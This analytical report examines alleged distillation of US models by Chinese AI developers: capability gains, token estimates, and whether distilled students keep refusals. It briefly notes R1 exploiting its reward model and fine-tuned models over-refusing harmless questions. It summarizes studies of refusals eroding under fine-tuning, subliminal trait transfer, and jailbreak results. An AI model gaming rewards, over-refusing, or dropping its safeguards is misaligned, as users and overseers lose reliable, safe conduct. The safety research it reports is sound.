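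The timing gives some reason to doubt the strongest claims. Chinese developers did most of their catching up before January 2025, and the advisory dates the campaigns from "at least late 2024". The gap then widened during 2025, when, according to the advisory, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax were all distilling US models. But earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and US laboratories improved quickly in 2025, so the Chinese companies might have fallen further behind without distillation. The narrower gap of mid-2026 coincides with the largest campaigns Anthropic has counted, but Chinese developers were also improving their own methods and buying more chips then.

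A direct test would compare two versions of the same model, one trained with the disputed answers and one without. The closest public equivalent is still R1-Zero, which scored within a few points of the finished R1 on the AIME without any example answers after pretraining. That result is good evidence that DeepSeek could teach a model to reason in January 2025 without copying reasoning traces, but it cannot show what DeepSeek's later models gained from the millions of exchanges that Anthropic recorded in July 2026.

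## How much of the teacher's capability does the student gain?

Researchers have openly distilled many other models, and their experiments show roughly which abilities a student gains and how much data it needs.

### History: the imitation models of 2023

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers put their model at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, including Meta's LLaMA, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, mostly posted online by users. In blind comparisons, about 70 crowd workers rated roughly 70% of the student models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

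Tests with fixed answers gave a very different picture. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that Wikipedia can answer, ChatGPT scored 31.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

Training on the broad collection made both models worse at facts, though they learned to imitate ChatGPT's manner closely. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time before this training and 81% of the time after training on 150 million tokens, about as often as ChatGPT did on a second try. In one example, the student explained a machine-learning algorithm in ChatGPT's usual layout and confident tone, but the explanation was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise could easily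 miss such errors.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use what it already knows. The conversations they used for fine-tuning amounted to about a thousandth of a pretraining corpus, too little to fill the gaps in LLaMA's knowledge. Switching to a larger base model helped far more than adding conversations. But imitation worked much better when it was limited to a narrow task. With only 6,000 examples, the larger LLaMA closed 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT.

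### Reasoning traces in 2025

Two projects in 2025 produced large gains from distillation. DeepSeek ran the bigger one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), another version of which appeared in Nature, describes distilling R1 into six open models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family. DeepSeek fine-tuned them on the roughly 800,000 examples it had used for R1 itself, which averaged 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion in total. For the reasoning problems, mostly mathematics and code, it kept only the traces that led to a correct answer. The students received no reinforcement learning.

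| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student scored within ten points of a teacher about twenty times its size. The smallest student's skill was narrow. It scored three times as high as GPT-4o on the AIME but much lower in science and programming. Its score of 33.8 on GPQA Diamond, a science test with four choices per question, is not far above the 25 expected from guessing.

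The other project, s1, used only 1,000 examples. According to *One Weird Trick for Better Reasoning*, the researchers gathered about 59,000 questions and discarded those that two Qwen models could already solve. They had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace for each of the rest, and chose 1,000 that covered many subjects. They then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. They later made a second version, s1.1, from the same questions with traces by R1. The model card by simplescaling, the project's name on the platform Hugging Face, gives these scores:

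| Model | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025, first paper | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 | 56.7 | 26.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 95.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled by DeepSeek | 800,000 | 72.6 | 46.1 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | Unknown | 40.0 | 37.5 | 81.4 | 75.2 |

On three of the four tests, s1.1 beat DeepSeek's own student of the same size with one eight-hundredth as many examples. The researchers' software helped by stopping both s1 models from finishing too early and appending the word "Wait" once or twice to make them reason further. On the first AIME paper of 2025, s1 solved 4 of the 15 problems and s1.1 solved 9. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a better teacher can matter more than a larger set of answers.

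The 2025 students did so much better than the 2023 students partly because they started from stronger base models. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the success of training on 1,000 examples as evidence that the ability to reason was already latent in the pretrained weights. The 2025 students also trained on worked reasoning, mostly for problems with checkable answers, whereas the 2023 students mostly saw finished chat answers on every subject. Both changes fit what Gudibande and colleagues found about base models and narrow imitation. Their finding about knowledge also seems to have held up. s1 beat o1-preview on the 2024 AIME but trailed it by more than 15 points on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of scientific knowledge.

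The Chinese companies pretrain strong base models of their own, so the 2025 results are the better guide to how much they could gain. But DeepSeek and the s1 researchers had access to their teachers' full reasoning, which US providers now try to hide.

### Distillation, reinforcement learning and the two in sequence

In DeepSeek's experiment, distillation beat reinforcement learning by 26 points on the AIME. In September 2026, Javaheri and colleagues at Oxford found that reinforcement learning did better for seven of the eight models they tested. Both methods used the same questions. For distillation, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained with reinforcement learning wrote one trace per question. The smallest student had a smaller teacher. The scores below are averages over three sets of mathematics problems for the five students that received all the treatments.

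| Student | Untrained | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |

The Oxford and DeepSeek results probably disagree because DeepSeek used a much stronger teacher. That teacher, R1, has 671 billion parameters, and its outputs could include methods that a 32-billion-parameter student was unlikely to discover by practice. The Oxford students had less to learn from their teacher. If this is right, a Chinese developer gains most from Claude or GPT in areas where its own model is far behind.

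Distilling before reinforcement learning added six or seven points for Llama and Gemma but only 0.5 to 1.3 for the Qwen models, which had started out better at mathematics. This suggests that a developer with a strong base model needs a teacher less, but the evidence is weak because the students were hundreds of times smaller than a model like Kimi K3 and the problems were easy by current standards.

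Two measures make it clearer how distillation prepares a student for reinforcement learning. Pass@1 is the probability that a model solves a problem in one attempt, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a student model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts before distillation and once in 100 afterward. An ordinary test would count both as failures, because the chance of success on a single attempt (pass@1) rises only from 0.01% to 1%. But the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts (pass@128) rises from 1.3% to 72%.

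That change matters because of how reinforcement learning works. DeepSeek's method has the model answer each question 16 times and gives every answer an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})},$$

where, in the simplest case, the reward $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. If one is right, its advantage is about 3.9 and that of each wrong answer about −0.26, so training strongly reinforces the success. Before distillation, the student in the example gets at least one right answer in 0.16% of its groups of 16. Afterwards it does so in about 15%, which makes the problem useful for practice some 90 times as often.

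The Oxford measurements fit this account. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 more, while distillation raised pass@k more at large $k$. The distillation loss heavily penalizes a student for giving low probability to an answer the teacher favors, so the student spreads its probability over many approaches, including some wrong ones. Reinforcement learning instead concentrates probability on approaches that already succeed.

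Only one model, a Qwen model specialized in mathematics, gained more from distillation than from reinforcement learning. It tended to write Python code and then make up the code's output. This often produced the right answer, so reinforcement learning strengthened the habit. The teacher's traces contained no code, and distillation removed the habit. The distilled version scored 84.7, and the version trained with reinforcement learning scored 79.3. Distillation can therefore replace a poor method that reinforcement learning alone would strengthen.

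### How many tokens the exchanges contain

Anthropic's February figures count exchanges, not tokens, so comparing them with training sets requires an assumption about the length of each exchange. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for Moonshot and MiniMax in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects. Both companies mostly wanted coding and other agent work. The NSA, CISA and FBI write of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which taken literally suggests closer to 1,000 tokens per exchange.

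| Assumed tokens per exchange | 150,000 exchanges (DeepSeek) | 13 million exchanges (MiniMax) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15 billion | 13 billion |
| 10,000 | 1.5 billion | 130 billion |
| 25,000 | 3.75 billion | 325 billion |

R1's fine-tuning set contained 4.3 billion tokens and Olmo 3's contained 20 billion, while DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's exchanges with the teacher model would equal a third of R1's fine-tuning set and 0.01% of V3's pretraining corpus. MiniMax's would equal 30 times R1's fine-tuning set and less than 1% of V3's pretraining corpus.

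The higher assumptions probably overstate the amount of useful material. Software agents usually resend the whole session with each request, so much of a long exchange is repeated text. Developers also discard poor answers before training. DeepSeek's requests for grades and rewritten answers may have been much shorter than coding sessions. At 1,000 tokens each, they would total about 3% of the size of R1's fine-tuning set. Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, but thought the Moonshot and MiniMax data could meaningfully improve a model's later training.

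He made that judgment in February, before Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. At 10,000 tokens each, those exchanges would total 1.5 trillion tokens, a tenth of V3's pretraining corpus. Even at 1,000 tokens each, they would be 35 times the size of R1's fine-tuning set. Developers running the largest campaigns are therefore more likely to lack good prompts and careful filtering than answers.

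### Why a small share of tokens can matter

Token counts are a poor measure of influence because developers use different data for different purposes. For R1, DeepSeek reported that initially fine-tuning V3's base model on "thousands" of reasoning examples raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, and that the reinforcement learning that followed raised it to 74.0%. Even 10,000 such examples of 5,000 tokens each would be only about three millionths of the pretraining corpus.

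R1-Zero did slightly better than that without any examples, so the examples did not determine how good the model could become at mathematics. They may have reduced the computing needed to get there. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU hours, while R1 took 41,000, plus 5,000 to produce the fine-tuning data. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek generated much of that data with models it had already trained. But a company that has no such model yet could use a rival's answers instead.

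A teacher can also help by grading answers. DeepSeek had V3 compare 66,000 pairs of answers four times each, then used the results to train a reward model, which scores answers for helpfulness. The reward model could then score any number of new answers without V3. At four comparisons per pair, 150,000 requests to Claude would grade 37,500 pairs, more than half of DeepSeek's total. But DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning, because with longer use the model learned to exploit the reward model's flaws. Lambert considers it very unlikely that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers live during a training run, since it had spread its access over so many accounts.

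Demonstrations of agent work are probably the most valuable teacher outputs per token. Mathematics attempts are easy to check, but software projects can take a long time to test, which DeepSeek gives as the reason it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering. R1 improved on V3 by only 7 points on one standard software engineering test. Transcripts of Claude navigating a large codebase would give a student a usable method before the student's developer had built any practice tasks. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* likewise says the main benefit is in domains that are new to a model, citing a physics benchmark on which US laboratories are far ahead.

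More answers from a stronger model do not always help the student. Lambert reports that researchers have repeatedly seen a student get worse after training on a particular teacher's outputs. Developers of open reasoning models have also found that a smaller model is often a better teacher than the strongest one available. A company that distills Claude successfully has therefore done research of its own.

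### Does Chinese progress rest on distillation?

The US agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' strategy and say it has greatly shortened their development times and lowered their costs. Lambert accepts that distillation is useful but doubts that it is crucial. His main argument is that fine-tuning on a teacher's answers comes early in a long training process, and the reinforcement learning that follows now accounts for more of a model's final performance than it used to. In reinforcement learning, the student must generate its own attempts, which takes up most of the computing, and a rival's answers cannot replace those attempts.

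Lambert's best example is GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in 2026. It has about 750 billion parameters, a third as many as Kimi K3, and beat K3 on many benchmarks and Claude Fable 5 on some. Zhipu used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and wrote that "scaling post-training is all we did", with more computing power and more, and more varied, practice tasks. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, he argues that nobody can simply distill practice environments or the systems that run them.

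That is true of the systems but less so of the tasks. According to Anthropic, Chinese developers have had Claude write such tasks. Zhipu's statement is also compatible with Anthropic's claim that Zhipu probably trained on Claude's outputs, because "post-training" can include fine-tuning on another model's answers. Beating Fable on some tests shows that Zhipu did more than imitate it, but a developer can start from a teacher's answers and then surpass the teacher through reinforcement learning.

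Lambert also offers explanations for the narrow gap other than copying. He thinks Chinese companies release a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, so comparing public models means comparing new Chinese work with older American work. American data companies sell practice environments to Chinese laboratories. Zhipu watches public benchmarks closely because its share price depends on them. These factors make benchmark scores harder to interpret. SCSP already warns that the scores cannot separate distillation from genuine engineering gains.

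*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) reaches a similar view. It calls a frontier model's outputs an efficient way to start a student reasoning, especially when a developer adds them before pretraining ends, but says that Chinese laboratories would not suffer greatly without them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives some reason for doubt. It notes that many of the most important advances, including reasoning models, came from the companies with the most computing power, and sees no reason to expect poorer laboratories to innovate faster. If that is right, Chinese companies with fewer chips must be keeping up partly by copying, though they could copy much of what they need from published research without querying Claude.

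NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3, given the dates. The few weeks available would have left very little time for the filtering and extensive reinforcement learning that he says normally follow fine-tuning.

The wider dispute is partly about what "core" means. R1's stages make the claim plausible if it means that the companies would be slower or spend more without distillation. R1-Zero is evidence against the stronger claim that they could not reach their present level without it, at least for mathematics in early 2025.

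### What evidence would settle it

A fair comparison would have to give the same reinforcement learning to two versions of a model, one trained with the teacher's answers and one without. If the version without the answers caught up after modest extra training, distillation would mainly save time. If it stayed behind however long it trained, the agencies would be right in the stronger sense. A US provider could come close to this test by fine-tuning an open Chinese base model on transcripts from the provider's own model, if it had enough computing power to follow this with serious reinforcement learning. The Oxford experiments had this design, but used small students and a weak teacher.

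If Chinese AI companies lost access to US models, their progress afterwards would help show how much they depend on distillation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that the loss would set them back temporarily and would hurt independent companies such as Moonshot most and large technology companies least, because the large ones have plenty of data from their own products. If distillation is indispensable, the setback should last and should also affect large companies such as Alibaba. The result would be hard to interpret if chip supplies changed at the same time, or if the companies switched to open-weight models as teachers.

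Outsiders could also compare models skill by skill. If a company's models depend on Claude, they should improve suddenly at the skills the company requested, soon after it gained access, and change little at other skills. Gains that began before the requests, or that were just as large in other skills, would support Lambert's view. Anthropic knows the dates and subjects of the requests it detected, so it could publish this comparison without seeing its rivals' training data.

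## Does the student learn to refuse what its teacher refuses?

A developer who wants coding ability has little reason to send the teacher prompts it would refuse, so the student's training data may contain no refusals. Any refusals by the student would then have to come from its earlier training or from safety training the developer adds later.

### How a student loses refusals

Coding and mathematics prompts draw few refusals, and ordinary quality checks remove most of those. When DeepSeek prepared R1's reasoning examples, it kept only those that led to a correct answer. A refusal never gives the correct answer, so this check removes refusals without targeting them. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) used a similar check on models' answers to 16,364 science and engineering questions. Their final training data contained no harmful requests and no refusals.

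The student can also stop refusing requests it used to refuse. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the developer means no harm. One likely reason, from later work that Tang and Yen cite, is that safety training depends heavily on the first few tokens of an answer. A model that begins "I can't help with that" seldom goes on to help, and training on a teacher's answers changes how the student begins its own.

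As an invented example, suppose the teacher starts most answers with "Let me work through this". Before training, the student starts 1% of its answers to harmless questions that way, and afterwards 99%. In the softmax formula, the score for that opening must rise by

$$\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} - \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 9.2$$

relative to the alternatives. Now take a harmful request that the student used to refuse 99.8% of the time, with a 0.2% chance of the new opening. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so part of the increase carries over. If half of it does, the student still refuses 83% of the time. If three-quarters does, it refuses 34% of the time, and if all of it does, 5%. The training data contain no harmful requests, so nothing in them corrects the drop.

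### Experiments with harmless training data

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in three teacher-student pairs of open models. Each student was a small chat model from the same family as its teacher. It trained on about 15,000 ordinary instructions with written answers, learning partly from those answers and partly from the teacher's probabilities.

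The researchers tried a chat format, which surrounds each prompt with the markers that indicate whose turn it is in a chat, and a plain format, which omits them. They also fine-tuned each student on the same written answers without any teacher. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on two standard tests. All the tests used the chat format.

| Student | Test | Before training | Distillation, plain format | Distillation, chat format | No teacher, chat format |
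|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 28.7 |
| Gemma 2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 13.3 |
| Gemma 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |
| Qwen 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 41.7 |

Distillation in the chat format made every student more compliant with harmful requests, sometimes much more. It also made harmful and harmless prompts harder to tell apart in the student's internal activity, so the damage went beyond the wording of its answers. But the last column shows that Qwen's refusals weakened just as much without a teacher, as did Gemma's on SORRY-Bench. For these two models, much of the damage seems to come from fine-tuning on harmless material, regardless of who wrote it. The last column also most closely matches what a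 rival of OpenAI or Anthropic does, since the rival normally has only written answers and trains a chat model on them.

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format is the main cause, but their follow-up test only weakly supports this. Gemma complied with 18.3% of the SORRY-Bench requests when only the student used the chat format, and with 16.9% when only the teacher did. Compliance jumped to 51.4% only when both used it.

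Harmless data did much less damage in the experiment by König and colleagues, where students trained on an unaltered teacher's answers to harmless prompts hardly changed. The Llama-2 teacher complied with 1 of 100 harmful requests and its student with 2, while the figures for Qwen2.5 were 4 and 6. Teacher and student were copies of the same model, so the answers were close to what the student would have written anyway. Training on Claude's answers would change a Chinese model more, and would probably weaken its refusals more.

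Training a model to reason can be more damaging. Kini and colleagues compared reasoning models with their ordinary chat versions. On a set of adversarial prompts, the chat models resisted 80% of attempts to get a harmful answer, while models distilled from a stronger reasoning model resisted 20%.

The fall from 80% to 20% may overstate what distillation removed. DeepSeek made five of its six R1 students from Qwen and Llama models that had not been through chat training. If the distilled group includes those students, part of the gap exists because they never had safety training.

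A reasoning model can also become less safe without distillation, because reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher's answers. On prompts likely to draw offensive text, with neutral instructions, the average toxicity score was 17.7% for the chat models, 31.4% after reinforcement learning and 41.9% after supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces.

Besides making the models more compliant, the fine-tuning made them refuse harmless questions. When asked whether an ordinary act was wrong, the fine-tuned models refused to answer 82.7% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the chat models.

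Students can also fail to learn a teacher's caution on sensitive subjects. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to judge whether a question about religious or ethnic groups requires recognizing a real difference between them. The students learned from short explanations written by a teacher that had been instructed to avoid harmful content. Distillation made the students' judgments more accurate but some of their explanations worse. One student correctly decided that a Catholic diocese may prefer a Catholic to run its religious education, but wrote in its explanation that Catholics have "superior moral understanding".

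Pan and colleagues concluded that safety did not transfer automatically from the teacher. They had the same teacher write safer explanations for the cases that had got worse, and further training on these explanations fixed 72.6% of those cases. The study tested students' explanations, so it is only indirect evidence about refusals. But it fits the other results in one way, since the student learned the teacher's good behavior much better after the researchers asked for examples of it.

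### DeepSeek's distilled students

*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compares DeepSeek's six R1 students with their base models on risky questions in Chinese. The figures for R1 itself come from *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025).

| Models | Risky questions refused | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Six base models, average | 60.7% | 5.6% |
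| Six students of R1, average | 59.4% | 3.1% |
| The same students after safety training | 66.9% | 1.6% |
| R1, the teacher | 67.6% | 0% |

On average, the students refused about as often as their base models and came no closer to R1's rate. They gave fewer harmful answers, but their accuracy on a separate task, identifying risky content, fell slightly, from 76.2% to 74.0%. These results do not suggest a large loss of safeguards.

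The base models refused surprisingly often for models that mostly lacked chat training, so the comparison may have used the chat versions of Qwen and Llama instead. If so, the students reached the chat versions' refusal rate without the safety training those versions had, and they must have learned some refusals from R1's examples.

Refusal rates were lower on English tests. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter student fully refused only 26.5% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, and the 14-billion-parameter student 24.5%. On WildChat, they refused 49.6% and 51.4% respectively. These figures show that the students refused little, but without scores for the base models, they don't show that distillation made them refuse less.

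### When the training data include refusals

*RealSafe-R1* fine-tuned the students on about 15,000 reasoned answers that R1 wrote under explicit instructions to refuse harmful requests. On XSTest's unsafe prompts, the larger student's refusal rate rose from 26.5% to 81.0% and the smaller one's from 24.5% to 87.0%. Their scores in mathematics, science and programming stayed about the same. R1 had also written the training examples that led to the earlier, lower refusal rates, but from different prompts and under different instructions.

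The imitation models of 2023 gave an earlier sign of this. Gudibande and colleagues found that students of ChatGPT copied its manner better than its knowledge, and that they wrote less toxic text than the models they started from. The students had trained on ChatGPT's polite, cautious conversations about all kinds of subjects. However, they started from raw pretrained models with little safety training to lose, and writing less toxic text is not the same as refusing a dangerous request.

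Adding a teacher's safety examples to a student's training does not always work. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of safety data on Alibaba's small Qwen3 models. STAR-1 consists of 1,000 selected examples in which a larger model reasons from written safety rules. SafeChain also uses a larger model's safe answers and reasoning. The paper's own method, ThinkSafe, warns the student that a prompt is harmful, tells it to refuse, and then trains the student on the refusals it writes. The first two columns give the percentage of harmful answers on the StrongReject test.

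| Safety data | Harmful answers, Qwen3 0.6B | Harmful answers, Qwen3 1.7B | Harmless prompts refused, Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 36.1 | 1.2 |
| STAR-1, from a larger teacher | 38.0 | 7.7 | 10.8 |
| SafeChain, from a larger teacher | 72.8 | 57.5 | 1.6 |
| ThinkSafe, from the student itself | 33.9 | 9.6 | 2.0 |

STAR-1 worked well on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, though it also made the model refuse more harmless prompts. SafeChain made both models worse on this test, even though it reduced harmful answers on HarmBench. ThinkSafe, which uses no teacher, did about as well as STAR-1. A developer can therefore produce many refusals itself, so Chinese companies do not need Claude's refusals to build a model that refuses.

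The form of the safety training also matters. Tang and Yen trained a Qwen2.5 student in two ways, using prompts from the same safety dataset. Before this training, the student complied with 21% of HarmBench requests. Preference training, in which a model learns to favor the better of two answers, cut this to 7%, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 60%.

A student can also learn its teacher's safety reasoning without fully replacing its earlier behavior. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) distilled safety reasoning from seven teachers into six students. Larger teachers were safer themselves but did not reliably produce safer students. The students' unsafe answers tended to be close to what their base models would have written. In many of these cases, the student answered the same prompt safely in more than half of eight attempts.

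### Can refusals pass through unrelated text?

Subliminal learning could in principle pass a teacher's refusals on to a student whose training data contains none. Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and published the work in Nature in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In one experiment, they instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the numbers alone. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%.

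They also gave a mathematical explanation for the case where teacher and student start from the same weights, $\theta_0$. Suppose a little training moves the teacher to $\theta_0 + \delta$, and that this change $\delta$ contains the love of owls. On any prompt, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

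$$\Delta = \eta J^{\top} J \delta,$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Multiplying this by the teacher's change gives

$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The result is never negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompt was about. Training on numbers can therefore move the student toward liking owls.

König and colleagues measured how strong the effect is for refusals by dividing the rise in the student's harmful compliance by the rise in the teacher's. With the strongest intervention, the Qwen2.5 teacher's harmful answers rose from 4 in 100 to 92 and its student's from 6 to 60, so the share that transferred was

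$$\frac{60-6}{92-4} \approx 0.61.$$

The share was 0.32 for Llama-2. Llama-2 also seemed to have a threshold. When its teacher complied with 45 of 100 harmful requests, the student complied with only 5, but when the teacher complied with 94, the student complied with 25. The Qwen2.5 student became steadily more compliant as its teacher did.

The mathematical argument fails when the student has a different base model. The student's weights then start from different values and affect its output differently. Most of the difference between its answers and the teacher's comes from the two models' separate training, so a step that reduces this difference need not reproduce the change made to the teacher. Cloud and colleagues generally found little transfer between unrelated models, which fits this explanation. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba pretrain their own base models, so training them on Claude's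 Python code should do little to pass on its refusals.

Tang and Yen found an exception in October 2026. They trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on the same 22 scenarios, one to accept a risk of harm to people to reach a goal and the other to avoid that risk. Both versions then answered ordinary science and knowledge questions, and Tang and Yen trained students with different base models on the answers that were correct.

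The researchers tested the students on ManagerBench, in which a model must choose between pursuing its assigned goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. Qwen2.5 7B avoided the harm in 58.7% of scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher and in 31.0% after learning from the other teacher. For IBM's Granite 8B, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with teachers made from a Mistral model, the effect was weaker, and it almost disappeared in Granite.

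Part of the effect came from about 2% of the tokens, at points where the two teachers would have chosen different next words. Many were ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving these tokens out of the training cut the gap between the two Granite students from 23.5 points to 9.5, and between the two Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the effect.

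So a different base model does not always block a teacher's traits, but the students' compliance with harmful requests showed no consistent link to which teacher they had. This is weak evidence either way on whether refusals can pass between models, because the two teachers complied with almost the same share of HarmBench requests (5.5% and 5.0%).

The unaltered Qwen3-32B is more informative. It complied with 4.5% of HarmBench requests, while the Qwen2.5 student trained on its answers complied with 21.0% and the Granite student with 9.0%. Neither student matched the teacher, and the difference between them suggests that their own earlier training mattered more than the teacher's answers. If general caution about harm does transfer, as it did on ManagerBench, training on a careful model's answers could make a student somewhat safer. Training on Claude's answers would probably have a smaller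 effect, because Tang and Yen deliberately trained their teachers to differ on this trait.

### How Chinese models respond to harmful requests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has tested several Chinese models. Its newest published result on safeguards concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation with Britain's AI Security Institute, found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or from attacking a simulated company network. The evaluation tested hacking ability and includes no refusal rate for other harmful requests.

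CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published the same month, reports that Zhipu's model refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious or unauthorized purpose. It still refused most of them when CAISI used a publicly known jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around refusals. But it never refused during ten tasks that required it to develop an exploit step by step. GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend more on whether a request is openly malicious than on the work itself. Any developer would find it hard to separate harmful exploit work from legitimate work, because security researchers also write exploits to test defenses.

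On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 gave full answers more often than the US models but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from its downloaded weights, without any filter that Zhipu might use in its own service, but tested the US models with their providers' filters on. Part of the gap with the US models may therefore come from filters, which no student could have learned from a teacher's answers.

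CAISI's evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, published in December 2025, covered ability and political censorship but not harmful requests. In its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, CAISI used a common jailbreak to get R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1, to respond to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. It also found DeepSeek's agents much easier to hijack. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran these models from local weights too.

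A jailbreak test measures how easily someone can defeat a model's refusals, so a model can fail it badly and still decline nearly every plain request. Newer Chinese models show this pattern. The research organization FAR.AI made direct requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. *Security Stress Test* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro blocked all of them. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), by Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, gives a compliance rate of 0.3% for Moonshot's model. The US agencies accuse both companies, among others, of distilling Claude and GPT. If the accusations are right, models built with distillation can still refuse harmful requests, though the developers may have had to train the refusals separately.

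### Why a weak refusal rate does not identify the cause

Critics often mention weak safeguards and distillation together. Just Security, a US law and policy journal, reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and scams, and soon afterwards lists distillation among the ways Chinese developers build such models. The refusal rates don't show that distillation made the models unsafe, though readers could easily conclude that it did.

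The teacher may refuse little itself. *DeepSeek-R1* reports DeepSeek's own safety comparison, in which R1 gave unsafe answers in more than 20% of cases when run without its separate risk filter. That put it in the worst group, along with GPT-4o. The US agencies' advisory lists GPT-4o among the models DeepSeek allegedly distilled for R1 and V3, so a student that had copied GPT-4o's refusals perfectly could still have scored about as badly as R1 did. With the filter on, R1's rate fell to around 10%, level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, so how safe the same weights look depends on whether the operator uses the filter.

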